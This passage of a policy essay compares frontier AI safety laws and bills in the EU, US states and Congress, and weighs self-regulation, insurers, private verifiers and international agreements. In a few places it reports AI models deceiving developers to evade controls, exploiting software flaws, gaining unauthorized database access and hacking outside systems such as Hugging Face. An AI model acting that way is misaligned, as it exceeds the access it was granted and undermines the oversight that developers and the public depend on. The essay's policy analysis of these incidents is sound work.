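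Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU can therefore remove a model before it has hurt anybody, although it does not license models in advance. It is less clear how far the duties cover a model that a company uses only internally.

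### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is almost exactly the risk test. But most of its provisions require disclosure, not any particular level of care.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model when they release it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more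 than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

New York and Illinois copied much of this.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
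| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois deadlines come from Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the start dates from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The annual audit is the main new requirement. Neither of the other states makes a developer hire an outsider to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois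 Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers sell their models nationwide. All three laws also let a company meet some duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Both points weaken the common complaint that state laws leave companies with a patchwork of rules, at least for frontier safety.

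John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument, because a statute from early 2025 that listed the required tests would have been out of date by the time anyone enforced it, whereas a duty on developers to publish their tests and then perform them stays current.

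The drawback is that a company can comply by following a weak framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September asking that the government, not the companies, set the standards. The group had earlier warned, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that officials would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General to detect breaches. The Illinois audits will partly address this, but not until 2028.

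The penalties are also small. A company with $50 billion in revenue would risk $1 million under SB 53 and up to $1.5 billion under the AI Act.

SB 53 also departs from the risk test in how it defines a reportable incident. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". A developer must therefore report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone died or was injured. If thieves copied a model capable of designing weapons but had not yet used it, the developer would not have to report the theft under that category, even though a warning would be most useful then.

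As an exception, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one was hurt, when the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California may soon go further. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a state power to shut down AI in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

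### The federal bills

Congress has passed no frontier safety law. A draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have put rules like the states' into federal law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would have overridden so many state laws. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in court. That plan would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

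*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
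| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, including by emergency order | The regulator, whose approval a company needs before release | The government, if it finds a model dangerous |
| Federal safety standards | Binding, and set by the government | Release depends on a licence | None that bind |
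| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The last row reverses the position from earlier in the year. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

Who should test AI models depends mostly on who can hire enough competent people and keep them independent. A company that chooses and pays its own examiner has influence over it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies rated many bad ones as safe. The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would guard against this by requiring examiners to hold a federal licence and prove their independence from the AI industry. An examiner could lose its licence if a model it had approved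 turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had spotted the fault and the company had ignored it.

Government testers avoid the conflict of interest over fees, but the agency has to compete for them with the companies it examines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private testing industry. It also warns that a rule requiring tests before release will bind companies only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff to keep up. The SAFE AI Act seems better designed on this point, provided that Congress funds it.

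The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow. Delay would keep a safe model off the market under the MONITOR Act's licence requirement, but would let a dangerous one through if the regulator had only a power to block. Which mistake is worse depends on the model, so a sensible law might require a licence only for models that show particular dangerous capabilities.

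Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three. It would require testing before a company uses a model internally, hold developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let the regulator limit the growth of capabilities. In their view, its main fault is that the emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for developers to release several generations of models.

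Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower bill that deals only with incident reports, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The July FRONTIER text likewise counted the theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical incident even if no one was injured, which improves on California's definition.

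### When nobody knows the probability

The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses a version of Hand's calculation. A model's risks are acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. An examiner applying this test would need to know the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent at 5%, with wide disagreement. That is an opinion about the whole future of the technology, so it is not much help in deciding whether to release a particular model.

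The critics are right that such a standard invites false precision. A developer that wants to release a model and a regulator that wants to stop it can each choose an estimate that supports its position. In the worked example above, changing one guess by a factor of ten reversed the answer.

But uncertainty about the risk is a weaker objection to some rules than to others. Some precautions are so little burden that they pass the test on almost any estimate of the risk. Reporting a theft of weights takes a few hours of staff time, and protecting a whistleblower is a small burden unless the company has something to hide. Uncertainty is one of the better reasons to require testing, because testing is how people find out what the risk is. It is a much stronger objection to burdensome measures that produce no information, such as a long ban on all models above a certain size.

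### Arbitrary thresholds

Each of these laws applies only above a threshold, and the exact cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. A model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ calculations is not noticeably safer than one trained with slightly more. The amount of computing is also a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse as training becomes more efficient. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that such rules can miss smaller, efficiently trained models with worrying capabilities. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need another law.

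The July FRONTIER text would make this problem worse. It would let the regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better training methods are a reason to lower it.

Defenders of thresholds can point to the legal alcohol limit for drivers, which is also arbitrary at the margin. A driver at 0.079% is hardly safer than one at 0.081%, but a fixed limit makes the rule clear to everybody. A threshold based on computing power has the same advantage, because a developer knows how much computing power it will use before training starts but learns what the model can do only afterwards.

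Another paper from the Carnegie Endowment suggested regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, rather than the models themselves, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. This would adapt better to new methods, but it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Using both kinds of threshold would help only if meeting either one were enough. The July FRONTIER text instead required a developer to cross the computing line and have both high revenue and high spending before the main duties applied.

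The threshold of 50 casualties is harder to defend, because the laws count only casualties from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 200 teenagers over a year, this would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the teenagers died in separate incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June federal draft left out the single-incident condition. A legislature may have good reasons to cover pandemics and suicides in separate laws, but a calculation of expected deaths gives no reason to ignore the suicides.

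### Rights as one more cost

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. It would have limited government action against models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports critics' complaint that the bill's 50-person threshold let technology companies set an acceptable body count and put a price on human life. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

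SB 53 also uses a figure of 50, but there it determines which dangers a company must plan for, and other laws still protect people when fewer than 50 are harmed. A threshold that stops the government from intervening until 50 lives are at stake is much harder to justify, because it protects the company at the expense of smaller groups in danger.

The complaint about pricing lives applies to the risk test in general. In 1973 Ford sent American regulators an analysis of a proposed rule to prevent fuel fires in rollovers. Ford valued 180 burn deaths at $200,000 each, added the cost of injuries and burnt cars, and concluded that an $11 repair per vehicle was not worth making. The document became notorious when journalists connected it with the exploding fuel tanks of the Ford Pinto.

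Part of the mistake was setting the value of a life too low. The repair would have been worth its cost at about $700,000 a life, and regulators today use a value well above that, even after adjusting for inflation. But a higher value does not answer the objection that the people who would burn were not the people who would save $11, and that nobody asked them. A follower of Dworkin would say that no saving to motorists, however large, should have outweighed their deaths.

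This objection cannot rule out all trade-offs between lives and money, just as a right against risk could not rule out driving. It is strongest when the danger falls on people who get little in return, as with the farmer in Malawi.

Precautions can violate rights as well. A developer could probably reduce the risk of bioterrorism by having staff read every user's private conversations and pass the worrying ones to the police. Even with the loss of privacy counted as a cost, this scheme might pass the risk test if the expected deaths were high enough. A legislature does not have to accept that result. It could use the calculation to choose between two and six weeks of testing, and still require something like a warrant before anyone reads a particular user's messages.

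## The case for professional codes, markets and voluntary rules

Most opponents of new AI laws accept many of the norms but doubt they should become law. They expect professions, customers, insurers and the companies themselves to uphold good norms more cheaply than the state could, and they want officials to rely mainly on existing laws.

### What the sceptics want

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute defends what he calls "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as allowing experiments unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws against specific abuses. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he asked Congress to set a national policy and stop the "Europeanization" of American technology law.

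Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries about irreversible mistakes. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that his "big concern is that we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". In 2025 he proposed that government-licensed private bodies should certify developers who volunteered, and that certified developers should be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He has since moved closer to regulation. According to the marketing blog SmarterX, he favours regulating the labs themselves through certified auditors in a 2026 essay, and considers the draft Great American AI Act the closest proposal yet to what he wants.

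In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come fast. Society would then have time to correct problems as they appeared. They prefer policies that help society absorb shocks over policies that keep powerful models in a few hands. They also support measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so on Norms 4 and 5 they are closer to the regulators than to Thierer.

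Only part of their argument has held up. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Slow adoption gave no protection against some of the recent incidents, because they began inside the developers' own test environments, before any customer had adopted the models.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the September accord between Trump and six AI companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Even Ball's own think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation,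 rejects laissez-faire. It published *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release.

### Regulators know less than developers

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people, much of it local and short-lived. Rizzo (2005) extends this argument to ethics in *The Problem of Moral Dirigisme*. Whether an act is right often depends on circumstances that only the person acting knows, so a state that tries to compel morality will often compel the wrong thing, even if everyone agrees on the principles.

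This fits AI quite well. Whether a model should answer a virologist's question depends on the wording, the user, the answers it has already given and what its filters will catch. The developer's staff can see all of these things, which legislators can't see when they write a statute. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) adds that people talk about "AI" as one object when it is a system of layers, and that blurring the layers together can make any risk seem to justify sweeping oversight.

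But Rizzo treats justice as an exceptional case, and most of the twelve norms concern what developers owe to other people. He also distinguishes knowing the better course from having an incentive to take it. A developer may know how dangerous its model is and release it anyway because a rival is about to release one. The state can address this without knowing more than the company does, by requiring the company to run tests and show someone the results.

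The government knows more than AI companies about some subjects. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's warheads, to test whether its models leaked dangerous nuclear information. The company could not have judged this alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

### Statutes age faster than models

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 let American police obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive then, and legislators assumed that anyone who left a message on a server for six months had abandoned it. Congress never removed the rule, although a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant.

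AI laws could age quickly. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, writes that even laws passed in relative haste "become outdated almost immediately". Forecasts are a poor guide to what will be needed. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that forecasters underestimated solar power's growth for more than a decade, while it continued at roughly 25% a year. Ball thinks, by Wiblin's account of their interview, that "we just don't know enough yet about the shape of this technology".

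Voluntary codes are quicker to write than laws, though companies may not keep their promises. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations had begun only two months earlier, after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland.

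GovAI describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave society exposed. The sceptics are right about the danger of acting early but tend to understate the danger of waiting, because an industry that develops without rules will also resist changing later. Legislators can make bad policy easier to correct by giving a law an expiry date or letting a regulator update its details. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the Commission change the computing threshold for the most capable models without a new statute.

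### Who bears the cost

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, because established firms have more at stake than the public and more influence over officials. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026) found in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body. Stigler's argument gives reason to be suspicious of this agreement, though companies may also agree on a rule because it is good.

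Fixed costs are the more concrete worry. Suppose complying with a law takes 20 people who cost $500,000 each. That $10 million is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 2% for one that earns $500 million, and more than a start-up with revenue of $5 million could pay. California's frontier law partly avoids this problem by reserving its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million.

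Economists have measured these effects best for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018:

| Study | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) | Tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store, 2016–2019, and modelled demand and entry | About a third of apps left, and the arrival of new apps fell by half |
| Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) | Compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States | EU deals fell by about a quarter relative to American ones |
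| Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) | Tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites | Use of suppliers fell 15% within a week, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated |

These losses are serious, but the studies probably overstate some of them. Nearly every app developer with European users came under the GDPR at once, so the app study had no good comparison group of unaffected developers, and other changes in Google's store may explain part of the fall. If investors moved money from Europe to America, the venture study counted each such deal twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The number of website suppliers had recovered by the end of 2018. None of the studies puts a value on the extra privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

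Most figures for the cost of AI laws are forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the cost figures behind both estimates, replied that the larger one assumed companies did no testing or record-keeping of their own beforehand. Since the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, it will be years before the forecasts can be checked against actual costs.

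The GDPR is also a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety laws. It applies to a hairdresser with a mailing list, whereas the main duties in the American frontier laws apply to a handful of very rich companies.

### When a fine replaces a conscience

A subtler objection is that a legal minimum can weaken the motives that used to produce better conduct. The usual evidence is an experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000).

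Researchers observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when some came late, a teacher had to wait. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted latecomers. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for any parent who was at least ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at nearly twice its old level. The centres dropped the fine in week 17, but lateness stayed high until the study ended. At the other four centres, which never introduced a fine, lateness did not change much.

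The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, that the fine turned her time into a service they could buy, and that the guilt did not return when the price went back to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known how the centre might punish repeated lateness, and that the fine showed them the punishment would be mild. This explanation does not depend on guilt, so it applies more easily to companies. A developer that fears an unpredictable public backlash might worry less about breaking its safety framework on learning that the penalty is $1 million.

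Ten centres in one city are too few to support a general claim about human behaviour, and four weeks is a short time to wait for a norm to recover. The fine was also only about 0.7% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and a much larger one would presumably have worked. A $1 million fine on a company with $50 billion in revenue would be 0.002% of that revenue. The experiment is therefore a better argument against small fines than against law. Law can also strengthen a norm, as drink-driving laws probably did by helping to make the practice shameful.

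*Norms in Law and Economics* (McAdams and Rasmusen, 2005) distinguishes guilt, which people feel even if nobody finds out, from the loss of other people's esteem, which they can avoid by misbehaving in secret. A company feels no guilt, though its staff may. Outsiders cannot disapprove of a company for skipping a test if they never learn that it did. So laws that require disclosure or protect whistleblowers seem the least likely to replace conscience, because they help staff act on it and let the public react.

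### Professional codes

In Britain the General Medical Council sets standards for doctors, and a tribunal can bar a doctor from practising by striking them off the register. In 2010 the Council struck off Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper had linked the MMR vaccine to autism, after finding among other things that he had put children through invasive tests without proper ethical approval.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a society with about 100,000 members, has a code of ethics too. It tells computing professionals to avoid harm and to evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly. The association can expel a member who violates the code, but an expelled member can still write software. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas and showed the code to some of them. Those who saw it did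 not decide differently from the rest. The result is discouraging, though the study tested only a brief encounter with the code.

Medical self-regulation depends on law, though. Parliament created the register in 1858, and pretending to be a registered doctor is a crime. The law controls who may practise and leaves the profession to work out most of the norms. It also helps a doctor refuse unethical instructions from her employer, because a hospital cannot replace her with somebody unlicensed. An AI engineer who refuses to skip a safety test has no such protection.

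Licensing every AI engineer would be a mistake. The field has no settled body of good practice, many able people in it are self-taught, and executives rather than engineers decide when to release a model. A narrower scheme could license only the people who certify a model's safety tests. Britain does something similar with large reservoirs, which only engineers from an official panel may certify.

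### Insurers and buyers

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to examine the boilers it covered, and owners with dangerous boilers had to repair them or go without cover. Insurers could likewise push AI developers to prevent accidents by charging careless ones more.

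Insurers have been wary so far. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks to base prices on. Insurance also depends on the developer being liable, and Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, in comments published by LawAI (2025), call insurance "a complement to, not a replacement for" clear rules on liability.

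Buyers can impose norms through contracts, and the biggest buyer is the government. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) traces how this happened in cybersecurity. In 2014 NIST, an American standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing security risks. Federal auditors began using its categories in 2016, and in 2017 agencies had 90 days to report how they were applying it or risk trouble over their technology budgets. Contractors then adopted it too, and Ohio, Utah and other states gave companies that met such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The framework remains voluntary for most private companies.

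Liu contrasts this with Barack Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary scheme from 2012 that was meant to become law. The government was not Facebook's customer, so it had nothing to withhold, and the 2015 bill to enact the scheme never found a sponsor. The federal government buys a lot of AI, so it has some leverage over developers. But customers mostly use contracts to protect themselves. A bank that buys access to a model will insist on privacy for its data, but has little reason to pay extra for tests that reduce the risk of a pandemic.

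### Licensed private verifiers

The most ambitious alternative gives private organisations part of a regulator's job. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a system in which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to check developers against those outcomes. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and a nonprofit called Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Virginia has ordered a study, and a California bill that offered a shield from liability failed.

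Competing verifiers could update their methods as models change, which addresses the complaint that statutes go out of date. But since developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers, LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money if they judge it badly. This is a good idea, but if the article in Fortune is right, insurers can't price the risk until somebody like a verifier has measured it, so each scheme probably depends on the other.

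Verifiers would also have to compete with the labs for staff, as government testers do, and their work would be expensive. Albergotti reports that METR, an independent evaluator, used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI processing to investigate how OpenAI's system hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI paid the bill.

The Dispatch published a different criticism. Developers will join a voluntary scheme only if they fear the lawsuits it protects them from, so its supporters gain an interest in keeping liability law bad. Governments that leave the work to verifiers may also lose the ability to understand the technology.

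Stockbrokers have worked under such a system the longest. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recounts how the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept the power to step in, which its chairman called a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. FINRA, the private body that now polices brokers, can expel a firm, which usually puts it out of business. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

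Frazier concludes that an AI version would face the same dilemma. With little federal supervision, it would wield public power without answering to the public, and with a lot, it would become as slow as the agency it replaced. He would instead have several specialised private evaluators, each under an existing agency, and leave fines and bans to the government. Although Fathom promotes verifiers, its *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* concedes much of this. It observes that private governance of finance and the internet handled technical coordination well but always "required something more". The useful question is therefore how to divide the work between verifiers and the state.

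### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Liu, it asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access. Ropes & Gray (2026) quotes section 3(c), under which nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

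Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the order did not stay voluntary in practice. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found no workable way to enforce the ban and shut the models down for weeks. OpenAI delayed a model, reportedly at the government's request. Londoño calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than the openly strict system for approving new drugs, because the White House published no standard and the companies had no formal way to appeal.

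CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it. Londoño asks in *Cato's Londoño* (Cato Institute, 2026) whether a lab that made a false safety claim could still be held liable after the government had approved its model. This is a good question, but the public cannot answer it without seeing the framework.

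His remedy is for Congress to pass a statute with clear criteria, limited to significant risks and open to challenge. This is consistent with his opposition to heavy regulation, because a statute limits officials as well as companies. Even without a licensing law, a government can control a company by threatening it with export controls.

### Overriding state law

Many sceptics also want fewer legislatures to regulate AI. Thierer's *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* urged Congress to pause new AI rules while everyone learned more. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic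 discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). A president cannot repeal a state law, so such orders achieve little unless judges or Congress agree.

In a statement from the Cato Institute, Frazier warned that if states keep regulating out of fear, "the nation's AI hopes will drown in red tape". This warning is in some tension with the argument about knowledge. If nobody yet knows which rules work, 50 legislatures trying different ones should find out sooner than one Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" for this reason.

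The best reply is that the strictest state's rules on training and testing end up applying to everyone. This is much less true of rules about what users can do with a product, because a company can vary its product by location, as xAI did with Grok in Minnesota. A sensible federal law would therefore override state rules on how companies build models, if it replaced them with something adequate, but keep most state rules on how chatbots treat people.

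### Rivals abroad

Thierer told Congress that the United States must be ready to "win the computational revolution". A common fear is that strict rules at home will give China the lead. *Radical Optionality* raises a related risk, that restrictions will push development to places with less oversight.

This argument is stronger for some norms than for others. A limit on automated AI research (Norm 10) would slow the leading companies directly and give an advantage to any rival that ignored it. Protecting whistleblowers would barely slow them. Securing model weights against theft (Norm 6) helps a country keep its lead, since foreign governments are among the most likely thieves. China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, although much of this concerns political content.

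An international agreement would answer the argument more fully. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one led by the United States and China, which would limit the scale of training and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. Koonin (2026) doubts that such limits are enforceable, because verification is fundamentally harder for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. He thinks domestic rules on how people use AI are much more feasible.

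Governments have started to discuss international controls on AI. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement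 of this.

These talks weaken the claim that China would never accept limits, but they have not yet produced a verifiable one. An American legislator could reasonably cite them to support testing and reporting duties, but would be rash to use them to justify a unilateral slowdown.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Three of the four match what American state laws already require or what Congress is debating, so countries that signed would put themselves at little disadvantage to their rivals. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also indicated that the international principles should come before a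 British AI bill. If other governments also wait, the search for an agreement will give them one more reason not to legislate.

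## Do developers keep norms that no law enforces?

Leaving norms to the companies works only if the companies keep them. In *Law Versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct* (2002), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, offers a way to predict when they will. He treats law and morality as two systems of incentives that regulate conduct. Law threatens people with sanctions. Morality punishes bad behavior with guilt and disapproval, and rewards good behavior with praise and a good conscience.

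### When conscience is enough

Morality alone is a better tool than law wherever it is strong enough, because guilt and disapproval take almost no public resources to administer. It is strong enough for a broken lunch date, for example, because the person who breaks it gains little, the harm is small, and the friend left waiting knows whom to blame.

Law becomes necessary when the gain from misbehaving is large enough to outweigh guilt, when the harm is so grave that even rare lapses are too many, or when the moral sanction is weak or unlikely. Most people would not commit murder even if it were legal, but a law is needed because a few would. Hardly anyone has moral feelings about a company's deadline for filing its accounts, so the law alone has to enforce it. Shavell tentatively suggests that societies already divide conduct between law and morality roughly as they should.

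A frontier developer meets all of these conditions for needing law. The gain is enormous. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Much of that value depends on having one of the best models, and a model released a few months late may no longer be among them. The possible harm is enormous too. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

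Guilt is a weak sanction because only a company's staff can feel it, and they share the responsibility. An engineer who feels guilty about a rushed test can object, but someone else decides. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff do have leverage when they act together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman as chief executive, and the board gave way, though their demand was not about making models safer.

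The sanction is also unlikely, because outsiders seldom learn what a company did before a release. Suppose a developer gains $500 million by skipping a month of tests. It would lose $2 billion in business if the public found out, but the chance of that is only 1 in 20. The expected loss is $100 million, so skipping the tests pays. A fine of $1 million, the maximum under California's frontier law, would hardly change this even if the state caught every breach. But if disclosure rules and protected whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 1 in 2, the expected loss would be $1 billion, more than the gain. The figures other than the fine are invented, but the example suggests that a law with small penalties can still do a lot of good by making misconduct visible.

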